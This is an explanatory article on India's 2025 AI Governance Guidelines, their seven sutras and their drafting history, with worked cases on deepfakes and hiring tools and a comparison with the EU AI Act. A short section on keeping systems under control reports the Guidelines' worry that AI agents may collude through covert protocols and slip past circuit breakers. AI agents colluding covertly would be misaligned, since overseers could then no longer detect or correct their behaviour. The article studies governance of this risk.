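# India's AI Governance Guidelines and their seven sutras

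## What are India's AI Governance Guidelines, and what do the seven sutras say?

The India AI Governance Guidelines are a policy document that India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released on 5 November 2025. They describe how the Indian government plans to encourage the use of artificial intelligence while limiting its harms, and they begin with seven guiding principles, called sutras. The Guidelines are not legally binding. They propose to govern AI through existing Indian laws, voluntary codes and commitments by companies, and regulators that each supervise one industry, such as the Reserve Bank of India for banking or the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) for telecoms. This light-touch approach avoids licences, prior approvals and new general duties where possible. The European Union, by contrast, adopted a binding AI Act in 2024. In 2026, the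 Indian government also began to consider a separate AI law.

### Status and structure

MeitY published the Guidelines under the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that funds computing capacity, datasets and training. Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, unveiled them a few months before an international AI summit in New Delhi. The Press Information Bureau's official release, *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025), describes them as a "foundational reference" for policymakers, researchers and industry. Most of MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* consists of recommendations from the drafting committee, including one to set up the main new institution, an AI Governance Group (AIGG) that would coordinate policy across ministries.

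Jitin Prasada, the minister of state for electronics and information technology, told the upper house of parliament on 19 December 2025 that the guidelines are principle-based and "not prescriptive". They introduce no new statutory mechanisms such as independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies, he said, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). The release's headline is hard to reconcile with this, because a document without legal force cannot stop anyone from deploying a risky system. Any restriction must come from a statute already in force and a regulator willing to apply it.

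The document has four parts. Part 1 contains the sutras. Part 2 gives recommendations under six "pillars": infrastructure, capacity building, policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability, and institutions. Part 3 is an action plan with short-, medium- and long-term steps but no dates, and it leaves adopting new laws to the long term. Part 4 offers six points of practical guidance to companies and six to regulators. The advice to companies begins with obeying Indian law, which already binds them, and also includes steps that the document alone does not require, such as publishing reports on the risks of their systems.

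### From the March 2024 advisory to the final text

The drafting goes back to November 2023, when an advisory group under the Principal Scientific Adviser set up a subcommittee on AI governance. Before the subcommittee published anything, MeitY tried a much stricter approach. On 1 March 2024 it sent online platforms an advisory requiring them to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users, as quoted in LatestLY's *Seek Nod Before Launching AI Models in India*. Platforms also had to label such models as fallible, warn users through a consent pop-up and embed traceable metadata in AI-generated content. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) linked the advisory to an answer Google's chatbot Gemini gave to a journalist's question about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, shortly before national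 elections.

The permission rule lasted two weeks. On 15 March 2024, MeitY replaced the advisory with a version that still required labels on unreliable models but dropped the prior permission and the status reports that platforms had to file. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* points out that the ministry had left terms such as "untested" and "Indian Internet" without uniform definitions. Companies therefore could not be sure whether the rule covered their products. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, takes the withdrawal as a sign of the government's agility, but the withdrawal also suggests that the ministry announced the rule before working out what it applied to. The Guidelines advise regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licensing conditions "unless deemed necessary". Their account of the drafting does not mention the 2024 advisory, so its influence on that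 advice can only be inferred.

MeitY published the subcommittee's draft report for comment on 6 January 2025. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the data science and AI department at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, led the work. The draft already preferred existing laws to new ones and favoured a light touch, as the business forum USISPF noted in its *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). But the subcommittee organised its argument around harm. According to the law firm Fox Mandal's *Harm Mitigation as the Core Regulatory Principle for AI Governance*, the draft held that regulation should aim to minimise the risk of harm, and that enabling innovation is one way to do so, because gaps or unclear rules in the law may keep people from innovating. Sridhar (2025), in *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report*, thought the emphasis on harm was closer to the EU's approach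 than to the United Kingdom's "pro-innovation" policy, and warned that the draft's reliance on voluntary commitments could weaken that emphasis.

The consultation was due to close on 27 January but ran until 27 February. It drew more than 2,500 submissions from government bodies, universities, think tanks, companies, industry associations and individuals. In July 2025 MeitY appointed a drafting committee, again chaired by Ravindran, to review them and write the final document. Two other members of the subcommittee joined it: Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, and Sharad Sharma of iSPIRT, a foundation that promotes the Indian software industry.

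Observers disagree about how much the committee changed the draft. LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), a news report of the launch, describes the text as a heavily altered revision that puts less emphasis on minimising risk and favours innovation with guardrails. *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025), by the law firm AZB & Partners, presents the Guidelines as building on the draft's conceptual foundation. Each description fits a different part of the text. The Guidelines keep much of the draft's institutional design, including the national database of AI incidents and the voluntary commitments, and the proposed AIGG succeeds the draft's inter-ministerial committee. The subcommittee had looked to a planned Digital India Act for legislation, while the drafting committee recommends amending the Information Technology Act of 2000.

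The stated purpose did change. The drafting committee names economic growth, inclusive development, resilience and global competitiveness as the primary goal "at this stage", and makes mitigating risk one pillar of the framework. Ravindran said at the launch that the title uses "governance" instead of "regulation" because "we don't want it to be viewed as something that throttles AI adoption". The two texts differ less than their slogans suggest, because the subcommittee had already counted innovation as a form of harm reduction. Still, a regulator who starts from adoption will ask a company different questions than one who starts from harm.

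The list of principles also changed. The draft had eight, which the subcommittee drew up with reference to work by the OECD, NITI Aayog and the industry body NASSCOM. The Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025) criticised some of them as broad and undefined. The eight included privacy and security, but none of the seven sutras mentions privacy, which appears instead in Part 4 among the subjects of voluntary measures. The final list also drops "Do no harm", although the Press Information Bureau quotes Sood at the launch calling it the principle that "defines the spirit of the framework".

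### The seven sutras

The drafting committee took its new list from the Reserve Bank of India's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025), a framework for responsible AI in finance that a committee of the central bank published in August 2025. The report contains seven sutras. The bank's committee translates this Sanskrit word as "thread", with the idea that institutions should weave the principles through the whole life of an AI system. Four of that committee's eight members, including Ravindran and Ghosh, also sat on MeitY's drafting committee. The seven names and their order are the same in both documents, but the drafters rewrote the explanations to suit every sector and often loosened them.

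**Trust is the Foundation.** The committee wants trust throughout the value chain, from the builders of a system to its users. People should be able to trust the technology, the organisations that build it, the institutions that supervise it and the individuals who use it to do so responsibly. The committee argues that without trust, the benefits of AI will not arrive at scale. The Reserve Bank's committee had been stricter, calling trust "non-negotiable" in a sector that looks after people's money. MeitY's version drops that word and contains no specific duty that could be used to check a company's compliance.

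**People First.** Those who design and deploy AI systems should do so in ways that empower individuals and reflect the values of the people the technology serves. Humans should have final control "as far as possible". Part 2 gives one reason for this qualifier: no person can intervene in time in high-speed algorithmic trading, so the committee suggests circuit breakers and automated checks instead. That exception is sensible, but the phrase is not limited to such cases. In the FREE-AI report, humans have final authority and should be able to override the system. The report also says citizens should know when they are dealing with AI, but MeitY's version of the sutra leaves out the duty to inform them.

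**Innovation over Restraint** is aimed more at people who write rules than at people who build systems. Under it, governance frameworks should "actively encourage adoption", and innovators should act responsibly, aiming for the greatest overall benefit while reducing potential harm. The sutra's next sentence, on which its meaning depends, comes word for word from the FREE-AI report.

**Fairness and Equity.** Developers should, without qualification, design and test AI systems so that their outcomes are fair, unbiased and do not discriminate against anyone, including people from marginalised communities. The Reserve Bank's version is nearly the same, but it refers to access to financial services, while MeitY's refers to inclusive development in general. Neither committee chooses a measure of fairness. A lender could therefore claim to follow the sutra by approving equal shares of applicants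 from two groups or by making equally accurate predictions for both, although these two standards can conflict.

MeitY's rewriting matters most for **accountability**. The Reserve Bank's committee holds the entity that deploys an AI system accountable, so a bank remains fully accountable for the outcome however autonomous the system is. Under MeitY's sutra, both developers and deployers should remain "visible and accountable", and their share depends on the function they perform, the risk of harm and the due diligence expected of them. This suits sectors where a small firm builds its product on another company's model and can do little about the model's defects. But an injured person may not know whom to pursue, whereas a bank's customer can pursue the bank.

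**Understandable by Design.** AI systems "must" come with explanations and disclosures, "to the extent technically feasible", so that users and regulators can understand how a system works, how it affects the user and what results its deployer intends. The FREE-AI report also requires disclosures, but it expects the deploying institution to understand the outcomes. MeitY's guidelines thus widen the audience but weaken the requirement. They do not specify who decides what is feasible, and the developer will usually know more about that than the regulator does.

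**Safety, Resilience and Sustainability.** Designers should build in safeguards that minimise the risk of harm, and systems should be able to detect anomalies and give early warning. The Reserve Bank's committee lists physical, infrastructural and cyber risks, while MeitY's Guidelines refer more generally to robust and resilient systems. On the environment, the Guidelines ask developers to use resources sparingly and encourage smaller, "lightweight" models, where the committee had asked for energy efficiency and frugality.

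### "All other things being equal"

The disputed sentence in the third sutra reads, "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." Taken literally, it is a tie-breaker that applies only when a regulator finds two courses of action equal on safety, fairness and other concerns. The regulator should then prefer the one that allows more innovation. The word "responsible" narrows the sentence further by excluding reckless products.

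Many readers have taken the sutra more broadly, as a general priority for innovation, which its name suggests. AZB & Partners titled another version of their commentary *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines With Deliberate Focus On Enabling Innovation* (2025), which continues "Over Restraint". The government has encouraged the same reading in its official explainer, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026). The key takeaways at the top state that the Guidelines prioritise innovation over restraint, without any condition, although the sutra's full sentence appears further down.

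The two readings can lead to different decisions when innovation conflicts with another sutra. Suppose a hospital wants to install a program that sorts emergency patients faster than staff can check its decisions. If the preference for innovation is only a tie-breaker, it doesn't apply here, because the options aren't equal: installing the program would take the final decision away from doctors. The regulator would decide under People First, and might require that a doctor be able to overrule the program. If innovation has general priority, the regulator would have to show that human control is worth more here than the time saved, and might settle for keeping records and reviewing them later.

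Now suppose the program did well in city hospitals, but nobody has tested whether it is safe in rural clinics. If the sutra is a general priority, the clinics could install the program now and watch for errors. If it is only a tie-breaker, the answer depends on how the regulator counts a harm that nobody has yet measured. A regulator who gives weight to plausible but unproven dangers will seldom find a true tie, and can ask for tests first. But if the regulator gives those dangers no weight, almost every case will be a tie, and the tie-breaker will have the same effect as a general priority.

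The sutra's wording supports the tie-breaker reading, but the practical advice in the rest of MeitY's document supports something closer to a presumption in favour of innovation, which evidence of serious harm can overcome. The committee wants a risk framework based on "empirical evidence of harm", and in Part 4 it advises regulators to prioritise "real and present harm" and choose the least burdensome instrument that will work. It also takes account of threats to life, livelihood or well-being, and allows for additional obligations in sensitive uses.

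This matters more across the whole economy than in banking. In the Reserve Bank of India's report, the same sentence applies to institutions that already have a strong supervisor and are fully accountable for what their systems do. MeitY's guidelines extend it to sectors with weaker supervision, and they acknowledge limits on regulatory capacity and the lack of a lead regulator for emerging technologies.

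The Guidelines have no rule for ranking the sutras. Trust comes first and is called the foundation, but the Guidelines don't say that it overrides the others. The Reserve Bank's committee describes the seven as a connected whole in which each part reinforces the others, and MeitY's Guidelines call innovation and the mitigation of risk "seemingly competing but in fact complementary" interests. They are often complementary, but when they conflict, the sector regulator handling the case has to choose between them. Nothing in the Guidelines would prevent a banking supervisor and a health authority from settling the same conflict in opposite ways.

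## How are AI harms to be controlled without an AI act?

MeitY's Guidelines state that "at this stage, a separate law to regulate AI is not needed", based on the current assessment of risks. The drafting committee believes existing laws can deal with many of the risks if regulators enforce them promptly and consistently. This position is provisional, because the long-term part of the action plan includes new laws for "emerging risks and capabilities". But the committee doesn't specify what level of harm or which capability would justify introducing those laws sooner. Its risk assessment also had little support, since it recommends that India still develop its own way of classifying AI risks and start collecting data on AI harms.

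The committee's general approach is to regulate the uses of AI sector by sector, not the underlying technology. It proposes several instruments for this, only some of which are binding.

### Existing law and its gaps

The annexes to the Guidelines match AI harms with statutes. For example, misleading advertisements for an AI service come under the Consumer Protection Act of 2019, and manipulation of the stock market by trading algorithms comes under securities and banking law. These statutes are the strongest instrument available because they are backed by courts, regulators and penalties. But some fit AI badly. The committee wants a review of the act against prenatal sex selection, because people could find out the sex of a foetus by misusing AI models that read radiology images.

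The DPDP Act, one of the main statutes on the list, was not yet in force when MeitY released the Guidelines, because the government had not notified the rules needed to apply it. It notified them in mid-November 2025, but initially gave companies 18 months before most of their duties would begin. The committee also leaves open how the act will apply to AI. It asks how far the exemption for publicly available personal data covers model training, and whether a rule that limits data to the purpose for which it was collected is compatible with how modern AI systems work.

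A more basic problem is that the IT Act does not make clear who is liable for what an AI system generates. Section 79 protects an "intermediary", such as a social network or a telecom provider, from liability for what other people post or send, provided it does not initiate the transmission, select the recipient or modify the content. A chatbot or image generator produces the content itself, though at a user's request. The committee says that the immunity "appears" not to cover many such systems, and it recommends amending the act to define the roles and liability of developers, deployers and users. Without immunity, a company could face claims over output that none of its staff ever saw, but if the immunity does apply, a person defamed by a chatbot might have nobody to sue except the user who typed the question.

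The committee suggests considering a copyright exception that would help developers by allowing text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works, together with protections for copyright holders. Indian law allows limited "fair dealing" with protected works for private use and research, but not for commercial or institutional research, so it may not cover much AI training. The committee left the question to another committee, which the government's industry department had set up in April 2025. This second committee completed a first working paper in December 2025 and promised another within two months, but that paper had still not appeared in October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

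### A deepfake of a private person

Suppose a stranger clones a schoolteacher's face and voice and posts a video in which she seems to ask her pupils' parents for money. Section 66D of the IT Act punishes cheating by impersonation using a computer. The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, India's penal code of 2023, adds offences of cheating by personation, forgery and defamation, and its obscenity provisions would apply if the video were sexual. All of these laws target the person who made or spread the video, and the police first have to identify that person.

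The platform that carries the video is easier to find. MeitY tightened platforms' duties through amendments to the IT Rules, notified on 10 February 2026 and in force ten days later. The amendments define "synthetically generated information" as artificial or altered audio, images or video that seem real. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* explains that this covers voice cloning but not AI-generated text, although the older duties on unlawful text still apply. The definition plainly covers the teacher's video, but it excludes routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work.

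The amendments also require intermediaries that offer tools for creating or spreading synthetic content to label it prominently, according to DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026). Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) adds that they must record its provenance and take active steps to detect and block unlawful material. A company whose tool produced the teacher's video without a label could be in breach. A label will warn some parents, but a determined fraudster can look for a tool that doesn't add one, and the committee had noted that malicious actors can get around watermarks. By July 2026 the government had proposed a stricter rule that would require the label to stay visible throughout a video.

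Platforms must now remove unlawful content within three hours of a court or government order, down from 36. For nudity, sexual material and morphed images, the limit fell from 24 hours to two, according to MeitY's FAQ, *IT (Intermediary Guidelines & Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*. The two-hour limit runs from a complaint by the person shown, so the teacher can trigger it herself if the platform accepts that the video is a morphed image of her. The three-hour limit runs only from the order, which may take much longer than three hours to get.

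It is less clear whether she could pursue the company that built the model. The amended rules treat at least some providers of generation tools as intermediaries, but the committee doubted that section 79's immunity covers systems that generate content. A provider might therefore have an intermediary's duties under the rules without the immunity. Rules made under the IT Act can't settle this, because the act sets the limits of the immunity.

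These duties bind companies although Parliament has passed no AI act. Section 87 of the IT Act allows the government to make rules, and MeitY used that power in February, according to Chambers' *Government notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026* (2026). Section 79 protects a platform only if it exercises due diligence, and the rules set out what that requires. A platform that ignores a removal order risks losing its immunity and may then be liable for the video. In May, the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2026) relied on Section 79 and the rule about orders when it authorised notices to platforms about unlawful information.

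This way of making law is quick. MeitY published a draft in October 2025, before it released the Guidelines, and the final rules gave platforms only ten days to prepare. The drafters may also have been rushed, since MeitY (2026) had to issue a gazette notice on 26 February correcting a passage that cited the code of criminal procedure without the penal code. The rules are consistent with the Guidelines, which call harmful deepfakes "a growing menace to society" and ask for immediate action. But they reach AI only through online platforms and the content those platforms carry, so they do not cover harms such as a bank's model wrongly refusing a loan.

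### Voluntary measures and technical enforcement

For many other risks, the committee turns first to voluntary measures, such as codes of practice, technical standards and self-certification. Companies face no penalty for declining these measures, so the committee suggests rewards for adopting them, such as official ratings, technical help, easier access to venture capital or a place in a regulatory sandbox. A sandbox is a controlled trial in which a firm receives "reasonable legal immunities" and in return publishes what it tested, which safeguards it used and what risks it found. The committee also counts on pressure from competitors, civil society and parliamentary hearings. It wants the measures to match the risk. A transparency report and a complaints channel may be enough for a low-risk product, while uses in health or finance may need more.

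The Guidelines list 26 existing Indian standards on AI and data, all adopted from international ones, and the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body, has a voluntary standard for testing AI systems for bias. The committee expects some voluntary measures to become mandatory "as the industry matures", with sector regulators enforcing them, and expects experience with the measures to provide evidence for binding rules. Under the Guidelines, MeitY "may" publish a schedule to ensure compliance in the next 9 to 12 months, but it is not committed to doing so. It is unconfirmed whether a schedule appeared before that period ended in November 2026.

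The techno-legal approach is meant to depend less on goodwill. Engineers build a legal requirement into a system's design, so that the rule is technically difficult to break. The committee's main example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), which India first used in finance. There, people use digital consent tokens to permit the system to share their data. DEPA for AI Training would apply the same idea to the data developers use to build models. It would protect privacy when data enters training and make the use of personal data easier to audit.

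The committee acknowledges that privacy-protecting techniques can lower a model's performance on some benchmarks, and that DEPA can do little about what happens once a model is trained. It would not help the teacher if the fraudster used a finished model trained only on properly licensed data. The committee therefore wants DEPA used alongside audits for bias, transparency requirements and sector rules for high-risk uses. MeitY launched a handbook on DEPA for AI Training on 31 October 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy*, 2026). The handbook alone does not oblige anyone to use the system, and developers who can collect similar data from the open web have little reason to start.

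### Liability, complaints and incident reports

When AI causes harm, MeitY's committee wants graded liability, which would apply the accountability sutra to legal claims. A developer that tested a model and documented its weaknesses would be less liable than a deployer that ignored the warnings. The Reserve Bank's committee had gone further and called for a "tolerant" stance towards first-time or one-off errors in finance. MeitY's committee notes this proposal but says the "rule of law is paramount", and leaves enforcement strategy to each regulator.

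Graded liability needs legal backing to affect a lawsuit, and the government had not provided it by early 2026. MeitY's explainer of February 2026 still described "insufficient clarity" about how to attribute liability among developers, deployers and users. The IT Rules already require online platforms to have complaints channels, and the February amendments cut the time for handling some removal requests from 72 hours to 36. The Guidelines are inconsistent about other companies. One recommendation is to "mandate" grievance mechanisms, while the practical advice in Part 4 only asks companies to create them.

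The committee also proposes a national database of AI incidents. Companies, public bodies and individuals would report harms to it, and regulators could run smaller databases in a common format that the national system could search. Organisations would report in confidence and without the threat of penalties, because the committee expects them to hide their failures otherwise. A company may still prefer silence, since a leaked report could lead to bad publicity or a lawsuit. India is already stricter about cybersecurity incidents, which CERT-In, the national cyber response agency, has required organisations to report within six hours since 2022.

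The database has a modest place in the plan, but it is the main way to collect the evidence of harm that the committee wants regulators to rely on. The action plan schedules only the groundwork for the short term and the working database for the medium term. In the February explainer, the database was still a recommendation. Until reports come in, regulators can't tell whether a lack of recorded harm means that AI is safe or that harms are going unreported.

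### The new institutions

The government has set up the AIGG, under a longer name and with a different membership from the one the Guidelines proposed. MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), a memorandum of 13 April, makes the electronics and IT minister its chair. The Guidelines had suggested the Principal Scientific Adviser as chair, but the Adviser is an ordinary member. They had also proposed seats for regulators including TRAI, the Competition Commission, the Data Protection Board and the Reserve Bank. None of these regulators is among the ten members, who are ministers, senior officials and advisers. Their absence may make it harder for the group to coordinate policy across sector regulators, as it is supposed to do. The regulators keep their own powers, as IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group* confirms.

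Much of the group's mandate, such as studying gaps in the law and issuing guidelines to hold firms accountable under existing law, repeats the Guidelines. The memorandum also gives the group a large economic task, which is to draw up a ten-year plan for deploying AI, estimate its effects on jobs, and sort uses into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer" according to whether the data, skills, legal framework and labour market are ready. The "defer" category could become a way to restrain AI use, but the memorandum does not say what would happen if a company went ahead with a deferred use. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reports that within weeks officials expected the group to push for a unified legal framework for AI companies.

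An expert committee advises the group on new capabilities, risks and gaps in the law. MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) names six members: the ministry's secretary as chair, two professors (including Ravindran), and representatives of three industry bodies. The Guidelines had called for experience in law, public administration and national security as well as engineering. Half the seats belong to industry bodies whose own members would have to follow any new rules, and none is reserved for consumers or civil society.

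The committee wants the AI Safety Institute, which predates the Guidelines, to test AI systems, draft standards, study emerging risks and represent India in the international network of such institutes. The institute could advise regulators, but the regulators would enforce the rules.

### Keeping systems under control

The Guidelines list loss of control over AI systems as one of six main categories of risk. The committee is concerned that systems can change in ways that are hard to predict. It also warns that AI agents may communicate through covert protocols, or work together in ways that worsen security threats and spread disinformation. Its main remedy is human review at critical decision points, so that a person can check or override an output before it causes harm.

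Where a system acts too fast for that, circuit breakers would stop it automatically when its behaviour crosses a set limit. Such limits work best for dangers the designers have foreseen and can measure, such as a sudden price fall. They are less suited to covert cooperation between agents, which might stay within every limit. For critical sectors, the committee adds regular testing, monitoring, audit trails and reporting.

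The recommendations use the word "require" for human oversight in sensitive sectors, but only a regulator can make it a duty. The Guidelines also don't call for developers to test a powerful general-purpose model before release, because their approach is to govern applications. If a model is dangerous across many uses, each regulator will face the problem separately.

### TRAI's draft for telecom companies

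The telecom regulator, TRAI, is one example of a regulator taking up the task. On 30 October 2026 it published draft guidelines on responsible AI in telecom networks and services, based on the seven sutras (Rai, 2026, *TRAI & AI*). Their stated purpose is "consistent and responsible implementation" of MeitY's Guidelines in the sector, according to the official statement quoted in Prokerala's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026).

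The draft turns broad principles into tasks for named people. Each operator's board would approve an AI policy and a governance and safety committee under a senior executive. The committee would review the company's AI systems at least once every financial year (Kumar, 2026, *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms*). Operators would classify each system as high, medium or low risk. A system that manages network traffic might be high-risk because a wrong decision could cut off mobile service in an area, while a chatbot for routine questions might rank lower. Before using any system, the company would check that it is reliable and gives fair results. Employees would then monitor it and step in when it makes mistakes.

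In a September speech on the practical side of human control, TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, asked whether staff could quickly override a wrong decision and whether services could continue if an AI-dependent function became unavailable (The Pioneer, *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI*, 2026). The second question gets less attention in MeitY's document. An operator may have the right to switch off a system but be unable to exercise that right because the network no longer runs without the system.

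TRAI is stricter than MeitY on accountability. It would hold operators responsible for the outcomes of every AI system they use, including those they buy from vendors. The Reserve Bank committee takes a similar position on banks. An operator could still try to recover its losses from the vendor through their contract.

The draft also departs from the incident database's voluntary model. Companies would have to report critical or high-severity incidents to TRAI and keep central records of all AI incidents and related complaints. But Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory* points out that TRAI had not defined the severity levels or set reporting deadlines, so an operator could not tell whether it would have to report an hour's outage in one city, or how soon.

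TRAI took comments until 27 November 2026, and the draft places no duties on operators while it remains a proposal. Telecoms is a relatively easy case because the companies hold licences or similar authorisations and TRAI already supervises them. It knows whom to address and has staff who understand the networks. The maker of a companionship app or a tutoring program needs no such licence, and the Guidelines do not settle which regulator should write the equivalent rules for such products.

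## How does India's approach differ from the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies and public bodies in every member state without further national laws. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets duties according to the risk of each use of AI. According to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026), Indian officials have discussed the Act with their European counterparts, but the government has consistently said it does not intend to copy it.

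### What the EU act requires, and from when

The act's duties start in stages. The first, which took effect on 2 February 2025, ban practices such as social scoring, subliminal manipulation and inferring workers' emotions. No safeguard or paperwork can make a banned practice lawful, and a breach can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, as the online guide *Chapter II* explains.

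High-risk systems are legal but must meet set requirements. Some are safety components of regulated products such as lifts and toys. Others are used for purposes listed in the act's Annex III, such as recruitment, education, border control and access to essential services. Most of the requirements apply to the "provider", the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and fewer apply to the "deployer", the organisation that uses it.

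The act also has transparency duties. People should know when they are talking to a chatbot, and providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text as artificial. Developers of general-purpose models, which other companies can build into many products, must write technical documentation for the authorities and those companies. The most powerful models carry further duties because they may pose "systemic risk". EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, lists the act's separate criteria for this risk.

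The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for products. In November 2025 the European Commission published a *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the Digital Omnibus on AI, to delay and simplify parts of the act. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the rules would have applied to Annex III uses six months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards or guidance were available, and to products 12 months after, with final deadlines in case the standards never came. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* objected that this left companies with "a moving target".

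Parliament and the member states replaced the floating date with fixed ones. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final version of the Omnibus, took effect on 27 July. It sets the start at 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products. It also relaxes the duty to train staff in AI, so companies must now support their employees' "AI literacy" but need not guarantee any particular level. Smaller companies can file simpler documentation.

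Other changes made the act stricter. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards.

### Point by point

| | India | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | The Guidelines bind nobody, but the statutes they rely on do | Binding in all member states |
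| Timing of duties | Mostly after harm, except for synthetic content | High-risk duties start before sale or use, but only from December 2027 |
| Who classifies risk | Regulators, on evidence of harm in India | Legislators list the uses, and providers check their systems against the list |
| Model developers | No general duties | Documentation, with further duties for systemic risk |
| Enforcement | Existing regulators and courts; penalties vary by statute | National authorities and the EU's AI Office; fines up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
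| Public authorities | No AI-specific duties in the Guidelines | Registration and a rights assessment for high-risk uses |
| Person harmed | Complaint or lawsuit under whichever statute fits | Complaint to an authority and a right to an explanation; compensation under other laws |

India's February rules on labelling synthetic content took effect more than five months before the EU's marking duty began on 2 August. Providers whose generators were already on the EU market had until 2 December to comply. Unlike India's rules, the EU duty also covers text.

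EU legislators list in advance which uses they consider dangerous, whereas India has no such list. A provider in the EU may still conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though it serves a listed use, but it must then document its reasoning and register the system in a public database. The Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement, but Parliament and the member states restored it, according to the Council of the European Union's *Timeline*.

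The EU AI Act's duties on model developers matter to smaller companies that build on their models. A European firm that builds medical software on another company's model is entitled to information about that model. An Indian firm has to negotiate for it, and a large foreign developer may have little reason to agree.

The EU splits enforcement between the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, most systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, copy records and order daily penalty payments. National authorities supervise most other systems.

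The two approaches also treat the state differently. In *From Guidelines to Law*, Pattanaik (2026) argues that almost all of India's AI rules target platforms and private companies. His example is a widow in Hyderabad who lost her subsidised rice because a Telangana state welfare system confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name. Thousands of families lost benefits in this way and had to prove they were poor. Pattanaik writes that no law required an official to check the system's decision.

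In the EU, a system that decides who gets essential public benefits is high-risk. The authority would have to register its use and assess its effect on fundamental rights beforehand, as described in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary on the act. But these duties are not in force yet either, and public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

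### A hiring tool under both systems

Suppose a company in Pune and a company in Munich use the same program to shortlist job applicants. Its developer trained it on records of past hires, and it gives lower scores to people whose surnames and home districts were rare among those hires. This works against Dalits in Pune, whom other castes long treated as "untouchable", and against people from immigrant families in Munich. Nobody intended this, and the applicants see only a rejection.

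Annexure 4 of the Guidelines names four statutes for discrimination by recruitment tools but does not explain how they would apply. The closest match for the Dalit applicant is the Scheduled Castes and the Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act of 1989, a criminal law against specific acts such as violence, humiliation and boycotts. A prosecutor would have to show somebody committed one of these acts, which is difficult when the discrimination comes from a statistical pattern that nobody had noticed.

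The other three laws each protect a different group. The Transgender Persons (Protection of Rights) Act of 2019 forbids discrimination in recruitment by public and private employers. The Code on Wages of 2019 forbids sex discrimination in recruitment for the same or similar work. The Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act of 2016 specifically bans employment discrimination only in government establishments, so an applicant to a private company must rely on the act's more general ban on discrimination.

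None of the four protects someone whom the program rejects because of religion, or because of a disadvantaged caste outside the official schedules. The constitution guarantees equal opportunity in public employment, but that would not help someone rejected by a private company in Pune.

These statutes also don't require an employer to test a hiring program before using it. The fairness sutra recommends such tests but isn't binding. An applicant can therefore use the law only after being rejected, and only if they suspect the program and can find evidence against it.

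*What the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the act treats recruitment software as high-risk. Before selling it, the provider would have to set up a risk management system and check the training data for bias. To do that check, the provider needs some way to tell which applicants belong to a minority, which is normally sensitive information. The Omnibus allows the provider to use such data when strictly necessary, if synthetic or anonymised data would not work.

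The provider must then put the system through a conformity assessment, sign a declaration of compliance, attach the CE mark and register the system, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Of the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones may need an outside assessor, so the developer of a hiring program assesses its own product. A careless developer could approve a biased program, though it would leave records that an authority could inspect.

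The company in Munich has duties too. It must follow the provider's instructions, have a competent person oversee the program, monitor the results and stop using the program if it becomes a risk (Steptoe, *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems*, 2024). Breaches can cost it up to €15 million or 3% of turnover (Standard Intelligence, *Deployer handbook*).

The employer must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them (Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* lists this separately from the duty to inform existing workers). This notice may matter most to rejected applicants, who would otherwise have no reason to suspect that a system was involved. They could then ask for an explanation of its role under Article 86 of the act and complain to an authority under Article 85.

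None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The rules for employment start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*. A program lawfully on the market before that date is exempt unless its design changes significantly. The provider can keep selling copies of the same version. If the Munich company bought the program today, its applicants might not benefit from the rules for years.

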